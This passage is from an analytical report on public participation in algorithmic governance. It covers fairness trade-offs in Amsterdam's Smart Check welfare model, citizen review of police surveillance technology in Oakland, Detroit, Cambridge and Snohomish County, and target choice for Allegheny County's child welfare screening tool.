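That choice is defensible, but it has a drawback that applicants might have wanted to discuss. Judging from the published figures, city staff considered about 47 percent of Dutch and 60 percent of non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, which left a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants who could be wrongly flagged. If the city had met its goal exactly and wrongly flagged 13.70 percent of each group, a non-Dutch applicant who did not warrant investigation would have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, compared with 26 percent for a Dutch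 applicant in the same position.

### Why no model could equalise every measure

The same disagreement had arisen in the United States over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica showed that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk score. The tool's maker replied that a high-risk score was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both claims could be true, because the measures are tied together by an equation:

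false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of a group that has the outcome. PPV is precision, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of real cases that the model misses, or 1 minus recall. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, every term on the right side of the equation is equal except p/(1 − p). When p differs, the false positive rates must differ too, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly or finds no real cases. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, a gap about as large as the one between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam.

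For Amsterdam, p/(1 − p) is about 0.89 for Dutch applicants and 1.48 for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who needed no investigation, a model with the same precision and recall for both groups would therefore have flagged non-Dutch applicants about 1.7 times as often as Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim that isn't quite right, that narrowing the gap in false positive rates must widen the gap in false discovery rates, in flagging rates or in both. A model could flag 346 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, just as the original did for Dutch applicants. The groups would then match on the first three rows of the table, and the gap on the fourth would shrink from 18 points to 8. The gaps would narrow only because the model had become useless for non-Dutch applicants. It would find 209 of the 597 non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation,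 while picking 346 applications at random would find about 207. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes a related general result. If true rates differ between groups, a model can give them both equal flagging rates and equal error rates only if it has no predictive value.

Cities rarely need exact equality, though. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) found that if small gaps are acceptable, many models can keep precision, false positive rates and false negative rates all close across groups, even when true rates differ moderately. Tests on five real datasets supported this. More such models tend to exist when a programme selects only a few people. A city can therefore check in advance whether a given tolerance is mathematically possible, using only the true rates in each group. Residents could help decide how large a gap to accept, which is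 a more concrete question than whether a model is fair.

They could also help decide which fairness measure should take priority. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that triggers a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Smart Check fell somewhere between these cases, because a flag led only to a second look, but an official might then go through the applicant's bank statements.

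### How reweighting worked, and how the bias reversed

To correct the bias against migrants, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants whom staff had labelled as worth investigating and more to those without the label. For Western applicants it did the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staff had labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 counts as 1.25, the labelled and unlabelled applicants have about the same total weight.

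This worked on test cases. The model now wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants, and in internal testing it was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and that disparity also grew. The city later said that its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

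Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned of this kind of problem. He wrote that equal treatment of migrants overall would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular postcode, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

In the 2023 pilot, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could have consequences for the applicant. Bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with women now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch applicants. The city had found the same pattern among its caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports could not readily explain the reversal. Some of it may have been chance, because each group contained so few applications, and the city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

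The model also flagged too many people, and the likely cause of this is clearer. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7 percent of the people they dealt with. As an illustration, if half of the training cases and 7 percent of live applications deserved investigation, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9 percent. To flag only people with a real probability of at least 56 percent, the city would have needed a threshold near 0.94. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, though not the bias.

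### Conflicting accounts of the pilot

The city and the journalists disagree about how well the model performed. Open Research Amsterdam reports that it "appeared to perform better than the old method" and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations went up while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. These findings can't both be true of the same cases, because more investigations with the same success rate would mean more wrong flags. The city may have compared different periods or counted false positives differently.

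The journalists' account is better documented because they published their code and aggregate figures, while the city's account summarises an evaluation in one sentence. But privacy law prevented the journalists from accessing individual records, so they had to rely on the city to run their tests, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

It is also unclear what the model could be compared with. The Pulitzer Center's article says that a human reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports' methodology says that the model fully replaced the old process, which left nothing to compare it with during the pilot. The Algorithm Register may explain the difference, since it describes staff checking applications after the model had labelled them. If so, the staff already knew the model's label when they reviewed each case, and any claim that the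 model did better than caseworkers, or as well as them, would rest on caseworkers' results from an earlier period.

Sources also disagree on the dates. The pilot ran from April to August 2023 according to Open Research Amsterdam, from April to July according to the Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. According to most accounts, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it in November 2023. The city council endorsed his decision on 17 April, evidently in 2024, after debating the evaluation. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, which is hard to reconcile with either date.

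Lighthouse Reports puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of euros. The city estimates about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, but staff from several of its own teams did most of the work, so nobody has an exact total. If the city had stopped when the council advised it to, it would have saved at least the cost of the pilot.

### Did the pilot prove the council right?

The council was partly right about discrimination. Van der Vliet said the possibility of a discriminatory system was "precisely one of the reasons" for its opposition. But the council had singled out variables such as age, which the city removed, and the bias that appeared in the pilot was against women and Dutch nationals.

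The pilot's results are less relevant to whether the screening was proportionate. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, about 48 of the 1,600 in the pilot would have been, and the city profiled all 1,600 applicants to look for them. The objection that this was disproportionate would hold even if the model had found all 48. One reply is that Smart Check screened for serious mistakes as well as fraud, so there were more cases to find. Another is that it used information the city already had, such as addresses from the population register and assets from the application form. The hit rate can't settle the moral and legal question of whether scoring people on such records wrongs them.

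Even so, judging proportionality means weighing an intrusion against its benefit, and the council had also said that the model would add no significant value. If Lighthouse Reports' account of the pilot is correct, the council was right about that, at least for the model as the city ran it. De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to improve it. A higher threshold would probably have reduced the needless investigations, and a successful second pilot would have weakened the council's argument about value but not its argument about rights.

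The Participation Council's advice did not decide the matter. In early November 2023, De Zwart recommended ending the project for reasons close to the council's. Groot Wassink gave a political explanation, telling the city council that he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". Open Research Amsterdam credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" on Smart Check in a list of examples of citizen participation. The list omits that the advice was to stop, although Open Research Amsterdam's fuller account of the case includes it.

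Ending the project also returned applicants to caseworkers whose decisions the city had found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the existing system was biased and said the council had always said so. Its members had wanted the city to work instead on problems such as benefits that had not kept up with prices and constant demands for paperwork. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

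### The camera vehicle

Residents had more effect on another Amsterdam project, a vehicle that scans the streets with cameras and AI to help with planning and maintenance. ECNL's *Amsterdam's journey in participatory AI development* (2025) describes how the city involved them from 2023. An online survey of 862 people identified the main worries, and about 40 respondents discussed them in a focus group. A panel of 15, chosen to include both supporters and critics of AI, then worked with the designers over several sessions. The city set aside €30,000 for this and, in its tender, required AI suppliers to facilitate public input.

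The team changed its data retention rules, the vehicle's appearance and markings, and when, where and how often the vehicle scans. After each session, it sent participants a summary and documented how their input had affected the design, or why it could not follow a suggestion. This process added months to the schedule, and some people felt it slowed development without improving the result. ECNL, a European non-profit, reports that participants came to trust the city more and that both they and the staff saw the final system as more legitimate. It gives no figures, and it had an interest in the outcome because the project was a trial of its own method for involving the public.

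Members of the focus group also asked whether the vehicle should exist. The team let them discuss this and explore less intrusive alternatives, but development continued in the meantime. As with Smart Check, residents could not stop the project. But changes to the design could give them much of what they wanted, because someone who is uneasy about surveillance may accept a camera that scans less often and keeps its data under stricter rules. Smart Check's designers could remove a variable or adjust a weight, but such changes did not address the objection of applicants who did not want the city to score them.

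## Laws and resident panels that decide on police technology

Amsterdam's welfare recipients could advise the city to stop a screening model, but the city could continue anyway. Some American cities have passed laws that require a public review before police acquire surveillance technology. Others have asked residents chosen by lottery what the rules should be. In Oakland, Detroit, Cambridge and Snohomish County, elected councils kept the final decision. Oakland's law gives residents unusual leverage by letting them sue if the city ignores it, but reviewers there have still struggled to get information from the police.

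### How Oakland's ordinance works

Oakland, California, created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the city's port. It has nine volunteer seats: one for each of the seven council districts, one at large and one for the mayor's representative. *Petition for Writ* (2021), a lawsuit against the city, describes the commission as a body of "subject-matter experts" that advises the council.

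In 2018 the city passed a surveillance ordinance, which sets out how a department can get new technology:

1. The department writes a report on the technology's likely impact and a proposed policy for its use.
2. The commission discusses both in public and makes a recommendation.
3. The council votes. It may approve the technology only after considering the recommendation and finding that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties and civil rights are safeguarded.
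4. The department reports on its use of the technology every year. The commission can then recommend that use continue, that it stop or that the policy change, as the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) explains.

The council can issue a refusal that binds the police, but the commission cannot. The ACLU of Northern California, in *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*, welcomed the law as requiring approval from both bodies, but the wording that Pandey and Saxena quote only requires the council to consider the commission's recommendation before deciding. That is still more than most consultations offer, since the council can't lawfully skip the review. Twenty-five American jurisdictions had passed laws of this kind by 2021.

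### What Oakland's reviews changed

Some reviews changed what the police had asked for. The City of Oakland's *May 2 Meeting Packet* records one case in which the police proposed a single policy for remotely controlled cameras. It covered both cameras fixed to utility poles in covert operations, often under a court order, and cameras that officers hold at large public events. The commission told staff to separate the two uses and return with new documents.

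The commission also helped block whole categories of technology. CityLab (2019) credited its work with bringing Oakland close to a ban on facial recognition, which the council passed that July. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *PAC July 2 Special Meeting Packet* (2020) lists proposals to also prohibit predictive policing and biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their physical features. The council added both prohibitions to the ordinance in 2021.

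Other reviews affect paperwork more than policing. In April 2026, the commission questioned police about a tool that shows investigators whom a suspect is communicating with, but not what they say. The police agreed to add a line to their annual report stating that they had identified no violations of the city's surveillance policy, according to the commission's minutes (Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission, 2026).

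A commission can review only what departments show it. In September 2021 its chair, Brian Hofer, sued the city, the police department and the city attorney's office. He alleged that the two departments had broken the ordinance and California's public records law by withholding documents he had requested two years earlier, The Oaklandside (2021) reported. The ordinance lets anyone sue the city, and Hofer did so as an individual and as head of the non-profit Secure Justice, not on behalf of the commission. After he left the commission, Secure Justice sued again over licence plate data that police had allegedly shared with federal agencies, according to Briefly's *Oakland police hit with lawsuit for sharing license plate camera data*.

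Pandey and Saxena blame part of the problem on the nine volunteers having no full-time staff to gather information from departments and hold them to account. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Regular Meeting Agenda* (2025) also shows two vacant seats that September. A right to sue is valuable, but few volunteers have the time or the lawyers to use it.

### Detroit's facial recognition contract

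Detroit's police began using facial recognition in 2017 under a contract with DataWorks Plus, which the city signed without a council vote or public input. They connected the software to Project Green Light, a network of cameras at local businesses.

The council voted in September 2020 to renew the contract. A coalition of civil rights groups had argued against it at several hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the technology was racially biased and that Detroit was using it on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. Councilmember James Tate, explaining his vote, said victims of crime wanted police to have every available tool.

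Three months before the vote, councillors already had public reasons to doubt the software. Detroit police had wrongly arrested a Black man, Robert Williams, in January 2020 after a false match. That June, the police chief, James Craig, said the software used by itself would misidentify people about 96 percent of the time. His figure describes the software's suggestions before investigators check them, not the share of arrests that were wrong.

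Pandey and Saxena, who argue that official records filter out dissent, object that the council treated Petty's claim about racial injustice as one preference to weigh against others. But councillors may have understood her claim and given more weight to crime victims. Either way, the opponents had no power to stop the renewal.

Their organising did lead to a law, Detroit's 2021 Community Input Over Government Surveillance ordinance, which requires a public hearing and a council vote before the city deploys new surveillance technology. However, police may continue or expand surveillance without council approval in "exigent circumstances". Police decide what counts as exigent, and the approval process then moves to a closed session. Petty called this "a predictable slippery slope". Police may well need a tool within hours, such as during a kidnapping, and Oakland's law also has an emergency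 exception. The weakness in Detroit's version is that police themselves decide when the exception applies.

### Cambridge drops gunshot detection, then restores it

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones that detects loud noises and alerts police to possible gunfire. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had it since 2014. A council committee reviews an annual report under the city's surveillance ordinance, according to the City of Cambridge's *The Public Safety Committee* (2026).

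GBH (2026) reported that in May 2026 the Cambridge council voted 5–2, with two abstentions, to end its ShotSpotter contract. The city manager and the acting police commissioner had wanted to keep the system. Councillors who voted against it were worried about privacy and about federal agencies obtaining the data. Cambridge Day (2026) had reported that the vendor, SoundThinking, owns the data and only licenses it to the city. A lawyer for one of the groups opposing ShotSpotter said this left Cambridge unable to object to anything the company did with the data. A second Cambridge Day (2026) article noted there was no evidence that SoundThinking had supplied data to the federal government. Better accuracy would not have resolved the councillors' concerns or the objections of Amsterdam's advisory council.

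The refusal lasted less than three months. In July someone shot and killed Xavier Bautista, a city public works employee, and residents accused the city of leaving them out of decisions on violence and surveillance. In August the council restored ShotSpotter temporarily and ordered a civic assembly. Metcalf (2026) reported in *Cambridge launches first civic assembly to weigh ShotSpotter, surveillance technology* that the council kept the system on and postponed a further decision until the assembly had finished.

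### How often gunshot alerts are wrong

Cambridge police told a hearing in May that 35 percent of ShotSpotter alerts had been confirmed as gunfire. Some of the other 65 percent, which Cambridge Day described as false positives, may have been real shots that officers could not confirm. San Jose, California, counted false and unconfirmed alerts separately when it tried a rival system from Flock Safety. Wired (2024) reported that the city confirmed gunfire in 50 percent of 123 alerts and established that 34 percent were false, which leaves 16 percent unresolved.

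| City | Source of the figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | City police, 2026 | 35% of alerts confirmed as gunfire |
| San Jose (Flock Safety) | City privacy office | 50% confirmed, 34% found to be false |
| Boston | ACLU of Massachusetts, 2024 | 70% of alerts led to "dead ends" |
| New York | Audit, 2024 | 87% of alerts were false alarms |

These numbers all measure precision, the share of alerts that were real, and the cities may have used different standards of proof. Recall, the share of actual gunfire that a system detects, is harder to measure because nobody has a complete record of shots fired. Police in Fall River, Massachusetts, which dropped ShotSpotter in 2018, said it missed too many shootings and raised too many false alarms.

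The system can be useful despite its low precision. Cambridge police cited 11 incidents in which ShotSpotter detected gunfire and nobody called 911, according to Fox News. To judge the benefit, the council would also need to know what officers found when they arrived. It would then have to decide how many needless police visits to accept for each detected shooting that police would otherwise miss, a question a city might reasonably put to residents.

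### Cambridge's forty residents

The City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Civic Assembly on Public Safety Technologies* explains how the city chose the assembly's members. A computer picked 15,000 addresses at random from a list of 52,424, and one person at each could volunteer. Just over 400 did, a response rate of about 3 percent. Organisers then generated 1,000 possible panels of 40 people, each matching the city's population on a set of characteristics. On 5 October 2026 the mayor spun bingo cages to pick one of these panels.

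Volunteers could not all have the same chance of selection, because some groups sign up more readily than others, but the method keeps chances as equal as the panel's targets allow. In a hypothetical example, 40 of 400 volunteers live in public housing, and a 40-person panel needs eight of them. Each of those 40 volunteers has a one in five chance of selection, while the other 360 compete for 32 places and have about a one in 11 chance.

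The selection targets included age, education, housing, neighbourhood and experience of gun violence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Selects 40 Residents for Surveillance Tech Assembly Through Lottery* (2026). Fifteen percent of those chosen had personally experienced gun violence, and staff had knocked on doors in the neighbourhoods most affected by it. The published targets did not include experience of being stopped by police, although critics commonly complain that ShotSpotter leads to over-policing of minority neighbourhoods. Volunteers who match the population in age and housing may still think differently from the 97 percent who did not reply. To help people take part, the city offered $1,000 each, childcare and interpreters.

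The members' task was to consider whether, how and under what conditions Cambridge should use gunshot detection and overnight video surveillance in parks, so they could recommend using neither. The assembly only advises the council, which makes the decision.

Members met on four Saturdays, and in the first two sessions heard from surveillance researchers, activists, city officials and relatives of people affected by gun violence. Speakers included The Black Response, which has campaigned against ShotSpotter for years. Police presented three options for the parks, with 10, 15 or 25 new cameras, costing about $118,000 to $296,000. The Harvard Crimson's *Cambridge Surveillance Technology Resident Assembly Weighs ShotSpotter, Security Cameras in Second Meeting* (2026) reports that police based the number of cameras at each park on calls for service over two years, which ranged from 139 at Cambridge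 Common to 370 at Pigeon Park. As a proxy for need, call counts measure where people ask for police, but not whether a camera would have prevented or solved anything.

One member said cameras made her feel safe when she walked at night. Another asked whether better lighting or people patrolling the parks might work better. The city promised members evidence on effectiveness, and critics of ShotSpotter spoke to them, but it is unclear whether they saw the 35 percent figure for the system because the Crimson's report on the second session includes no accuracy figures.

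*In third meeting, surveillance tech civic assembly talks preferences* (Petersen, 2026) reported that members discussed what limits they might want on both technologies at the third session. The City of Cambridge's *Cambridge Civic Assembly to Finalize Recommendations for City Council in Last Session* (2026) announced that members would refine and vote on draft recommendations in the final session, on 5 December 2026. The council had not yet responded.

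### Snohomish County's recommendations on AI

Snohomish County, Washington, held an assembly in spring 2026 on how its government should use AI. The subject was wider than policing, but the county's existing tools included licence plate cameras and software that helps 911 operators decide what to ask callers. When members saw the list, one asked why the assembly was meeting if the county was already using these tools. The assembly had no power to stop their use, but the county council had agreed beforehand to receive its proposals and respond to them, according to *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, an account by Mehr Demokratie, a German group that campaigns for direct democracy.

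Sources differ on how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40 members. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), whose reporter spoke to the group, gives 29, as does Mehr Demokratie. Some of the original 40 may have dropped out.

The members spent three weekends hearing from speakers, working in small groups and acting out scenes such as a 911 call answered by an obtuse machine. Proposals needed 80 percent support to pass, and 35 of more than 50 passed. Members asked the county to disclose when staff use AI to answer residents' emails, to keep humans in charge of final decisions and to give people legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees. One member hoped the board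 would classify systems by risk and plan audits. A proposal that AI should not replace whole departments failed with 79 percent support, one vote short if all 29 members voted.

A group from the assembly was due to present the report to the council on 8 July. The council recognised the assembly's work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*), and councillors told KNKX they would consider turning recommendations into law. New America's announcement of a November public discussion with two of those councillors does not mention any such law.

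### Do residents know enough?

*Forty More Voices Won’t Make Cambridge Safer* (2026), an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, argues that Cambridge should not have asked a panel to do the work of elected officials. In its view, voters choose councillors to be well informed, consult the right experts and make value judgments, so councillors should be able to assess a gunshot detector themselves.

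The editorial is right that councillors have a mandate that a lottery does not give, and both assemblies respected this by leaving the decision to the council. Its point about expertise is less convincing, because most councillors are not specialists in acoustics or machine learning either, and the assembly members had several days to question people who were. Cambridge's council also reversed itself within three months, after a killing, which suggests that weighing safety against privacy was harder than understanding the equipment.

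Al Hleileh, a technology executive who addressed the Snohomish members, told Mehr Demokratie that they wanted to know what happens to their data when a vendor is sold, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a decision about a benefit. He said officials in his field usually ask about procurement timelines and selection criteria. Cambridge's trouble over who owns its ShotSpotter data shows that questions about vendors can matter a great deal.

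The panel heard from university professors, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway, but not from county staff, so members had nobody to ask how often a particular tool made mistakes in the county's own work. The county executive kept staff away, saying this would protect the panel's independence. Several members objected, as did Nate Nehring, a councillor who had recommended sending IT staff.

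That gap may have affected one of the more technical proposals. One group suggested that the county stop using any AI system whose error rate exceeded 15 percent in an audit, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 percent. Neither limit means much until someone defines the error rate. The hypothetical model for finding dangerous flats, for instance, was wrong about only 10 percent of all flats, so it would meet the 15 percent limit even though half of its flags were wrong. A gunshot detector with Cambridge's record might exceed both limits if the county counted every unconfirmed alert as an error. An engineer could have explained this in a few minutes, and the members could then have decided which kinds of error mattered most to them.

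## Deciding what a system should predict: child welfare screening in Allegheny County

People must decide what a system should predict before they can count its errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, officials and academics decided that the Allegheny Family Screening Tool should predict whether a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years, as a proxy for serious abuse and neglect. The tool seems to have made call screening modestly more accurate and to have narrowed some gaps between Black and white children. But most of these results come from comparing the tool with later decisions by the child welfare system itself. Official records don't show that any affected family helped choose the target.

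### From a phone call to a score

The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) began using the tool in August 2016. In September 2026, the department's web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still described the tool as in use.

Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every report of child abuse, including physical and sexual abuse. Staff can choose whether to investigate other reports, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use. The tool is for these reports, which made up 79 percent of the total in 2017.

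In the process Allegheny County DHS (2024) describes, a call screener checks the names of the people involved against the county's linked records, and software scores each child from 1 to 20. Screening uses the highest score in the household. If that score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives there, the screener sees a high-risk label instead of a number, and the default is to investigate. If it is 12 or less and every child is at least 7, the default is not to investigate. Supervisors can override both defaults and regularly do. The investigator who visits the family never sees the score.

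Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the design team. In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) explain how they built the second version, which the county introduced in late 2018. They used reports from 2010 to 2014 that the county had investigated, and began with 451 variables about the child, the family and the alleged perpetrator. They narrowed these to 126 using LASSO, a statistical method that drops weak predictors. The remaining variables included earlier reports, parents' time in jail and the mother's education. Each score covers 5 percent of cases, ranked by predicted risk. In tests, children were removed from home within two years in about 55 percent of cases with a score of 20.

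Given one random case that ended in removal and one that did not, the model scored the first higher 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 74 percent for Black children and 77 percent for others. Under the rules of the time, about a quarter of the test reports were labelled high-risk. Just under half of the labelled reports ended in removal, and these were just over half of all reports that ended in removal. The default would therefore have sent investigators to more families who kept their children than families who lost one, although some of those who kept them may still have needed help.

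### Removal as a proxy for harm

The first version of the tool used two models. One predicted whether a child would be removed from home if the county investigated, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again if it did not.

The team dropped the second target, a new report, in 2018. A high score on that target could simply reflect a custody dispute or several calls about one problem. Reporting was also the most racially disproportionate step in the process, so a model that predicted reports tended to over-represent Black children. Call screeners had found that the cases it ranked highest often did not seem to need investigation. The team also compared scores with hospital records and found that the second model added nothing to the first.

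These are good reasons, but they involve judgments about which harms matter and whose records to trust. The choice looks roughly like this:

| Possible target | What it captures | What may distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Another report | Concern among people who know the child | Custody disputes, repeat calls, racial differences in who gets reported |
| Court-ordered removal | Danger serious enough to convince a judge | Which families the county investigates and takes to court |
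| Hospital treatment for injury | Physical harm recorded outside the child welfare system | Accidents, and neglect that leaves no injury |

Vaithianathan and colleagues acknowledge "valid concerns" that a model trained on removals may predict how institutions respond to a family rather than the danger to the child. The county replies in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) that a judge decides on removal and that parents, children and the county all have lawyers, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency. A court hearing makes removal less dependent on any one official's opinion, but a judge sees only the families who reach court. If two children suffer the same neglect and only one has a teacher who reports it, only that child can end up in the data as a removal, and the model will learn to associate that child's circumstances with danger.

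To check whether the scores reflected physical harm, the designers linked them to records from the hospital that most children in the county use. The table shows the odds of a hospital visit after a high-risk report, relative to the odds after other reports. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Reason for visit | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
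| Abusive injury | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

The designers included cancer as a placebo, since a maltreatment score should not predict it. They concluded that the tool was identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries "only", but the table doesn't quite support this. For children who were not Black, a high-risk report was linked to cancer about as strongly as to abusive injury, and the 95 percent confidence interval for cancer (1.16 to 2.43) excludes 1. Childhood cancer is rare, so this may be chance. It could also mean that high-scoring families use this hospital more in general. The check does show some connection between the scores and injuries, though a weaker one for Black children.

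The county says on its web page that the tool estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". A parent reading that would not learn that the model predicts a court order. In 2024 DHS said it might show screeners separate scores for different outcomes instead of a single score. Somebody would still have to choose the outcomes, and parents could help choose them without knowing any statistics.

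### Who took part

DHS held six meetings about the project. At three early ones, it collected feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". It then held three open meetings to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results, and invited more than 30 groups, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union. It also updated existing advisory bodies. This was consultation, because the county kept the decision. DHS writes that feedback influenced the project throughout, but in that answer it names no change that resulted.

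Pandey and Saxena searched the official documents for affected families, who appear only as people whose data the tool uses. The county's process evaluation lists staff, managers, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge as stakeholders. Some parents may have come to the open meetings without anyone recording it, but the documents don't include anything they said. According to the process evaluation, people at the meetings discussed whether the tool would collect or share new data about families, and presenters explained that it used only data the county already had.

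Call screeners had more influence. Their doubts contributed to the decision to drop the second target. The designers also added the type of allegation to the model, partly because leaving it out may have made the scores less credible to staff. But screeners interviewed for DHS's 2024 review did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them, and they felt that managers discounted their feedback. Some reran the tool with slightly altered data to work out how it behaved.

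The county also commissioned an ethics review before launch, and hired Stanford University to evaluate the tool's impact and a consulting firm, Hornby Zeller Associates, to evaluate how staff introduced it. The two evaluations cost about $405,000 of the project's $1.19 million. The published breakdown does not list public engagement as a separate cost.

### The case for the most accurate instrument

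The ethicists Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill approved the tool in *Ethical Analysis* (2017). They start from the fact that staff must decide what to do about every report, with or without a model. Every method will miss some children in danger and wrongly flag some families, so the ethical question is how the model's errors compare with those of the alternatives. Dare and Gambrill believe that predictive models make fewer errors than checklists or experienced professionals, and that their error rates are easier to measure. On this view, a county that rejects the more accurate tool is choosing to make more mistakes about children. Pandey and Saxena quote the review as finding "significant ethical issues in not using the most accurate risk prediction measure". Allegheny County DHS endorsed that conclusion in its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017).

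Past screening decisions gave them a strong argument. Before the tool, screeners had declined to investigate one in four of the children whom the model scored as highest risk. Among children with such scores, nine in ten of those not investigated were reported again within two years, and half of those investigated went into foster care. Screeners also sent investigators to 48 percent of the lowest-risk cases, and 1 percent of these led to foster care. DHS also cites a California comparison between a similar model and the checklist that agencies there were using. Of the children in the model's top 7 percent, 74.9 percent entered foster care, compared with 50.3 percent of an equally large group that the checklist rated highest.

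Dare and Gambrill took seriously the risk that a model trained on biased records could reinforce racial bias. Black children in the county were almost three times as likely as white children to have contact with the child welfare system. Dare and Gambrill compared the risk with predictive policing, where biased records of stops and arrests lead to more stops and arrests. They considered the county's tool less dangerous because a high score leads to a visit by a professional, who can find out whether the child is at risk and offer help. They also thought it important that the county scores families only after someone has reported a concern, although the designers had considered scoring every child at birth.

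Their approval required the county to train staff, monitor the tool, keep interventions supportive and unintrusive, and provide services that work. To explain the last condition, they asked what good it does to diagnose more asthma if nobody treats it effectively.

The argument is persuasive when the methods being compared predict the same outcome. If staff are going to act on the risk of removal, they should estimate that risk as well as they can. But "most accurate" here means best at predicting what the child welfare system will record. Somebody who thinks that courts and caseworkers mistake poverty for neglect has no reason to want better forecasts of their decisions. The argument also assumes that investigations are helpful, or at least fairly harmless. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment with a child protection algorithm, notes that investigations can be "intrusive and traumatic".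 An investigation can also lead to the removal that the model predicts.

### What families and advocates objected to

In 2019, researchers led by Anna Brown held workshops with affected families and others. Pandey and Saxena describe one of the main objections from these workshops as "poverty-as-pathology", meaning treating poverty as a sign that a parent is dangerous. They found no official document in which the county considered this objection and accepted or rejected it. They also criticise the ethics review for never asking whether indicators of poverty should count towards a risk score. In that review, Dare and Gambrill warn that staff already draw negative conclusions from poverty and suggest that it might explain part of the racial gap in the records. But they discuss poverty as a source of stigma and of differences in need, and don't ask whether the model should use it.

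The objection has some basis in how the tool works. Its data come from 21 sources, including publicly funded mental health and drug treatment. A parent who pays privately for the same treatment leaves no record there. The first version also used records of welfare payments and food assistance. The designers removed these from the second version because the records no longer matched the data used to build the model, not because anyone had objected. But the second version includes a variable for the poverty rate. It also uses birth records, which the first version did not, to include whether Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. The published list of variables doesn't give their weights, so it doesn't show whether these two raise a family's score, or by how much.

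A defender could reply that hardship puts children at real risk, and that a model that leaves it out would miss some who need help. This argument is reasonable if a high score brings help with rent or childcare, but much weaker if it mainly brings an investigation.

Logan Stapleton, Min Hun Lee and others heard wider objections in 2022 from seven discussion groups with 35 people, including parents, lawyers and social workers, which Allegheny County DHS summarised in a 2024 review. Participants thought that predictive models widened surveillance, made the agency seem punitive and perpetuated racism. They wanted models to leave out demographic facts and postcodes, and affected families to have more say in how agencies use such tools. They also thought that the money would do more good if it went to families, which is an argument for having no predictive model.

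DHS wrote that these concerns "did not appear justified" and pointed out that the researchers had not shown participants the evidence on racial gaps. That is a reasonable response to the claim that the tool worsens racial disparities. It doesn't address the objections about surveillance, spending or who decides, which would remain even if the tool had removed every racial gap.

*Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that earlier research found families and child welfare workers who saw "considerable benefit" in certain proposed uses of predictive systems. The county could have learned which uses these were, and whether they included call screening, by asking parents before it chose one.

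### Whether screening improved

Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared about 31,000 children reported in the 19 months before the tool with about 34,000 reported in the 18 months after its full launch. They counted an investigation as accurate if staff took further action or someone reported the child again within 60 days, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if nobody reported the child again in that time.

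| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
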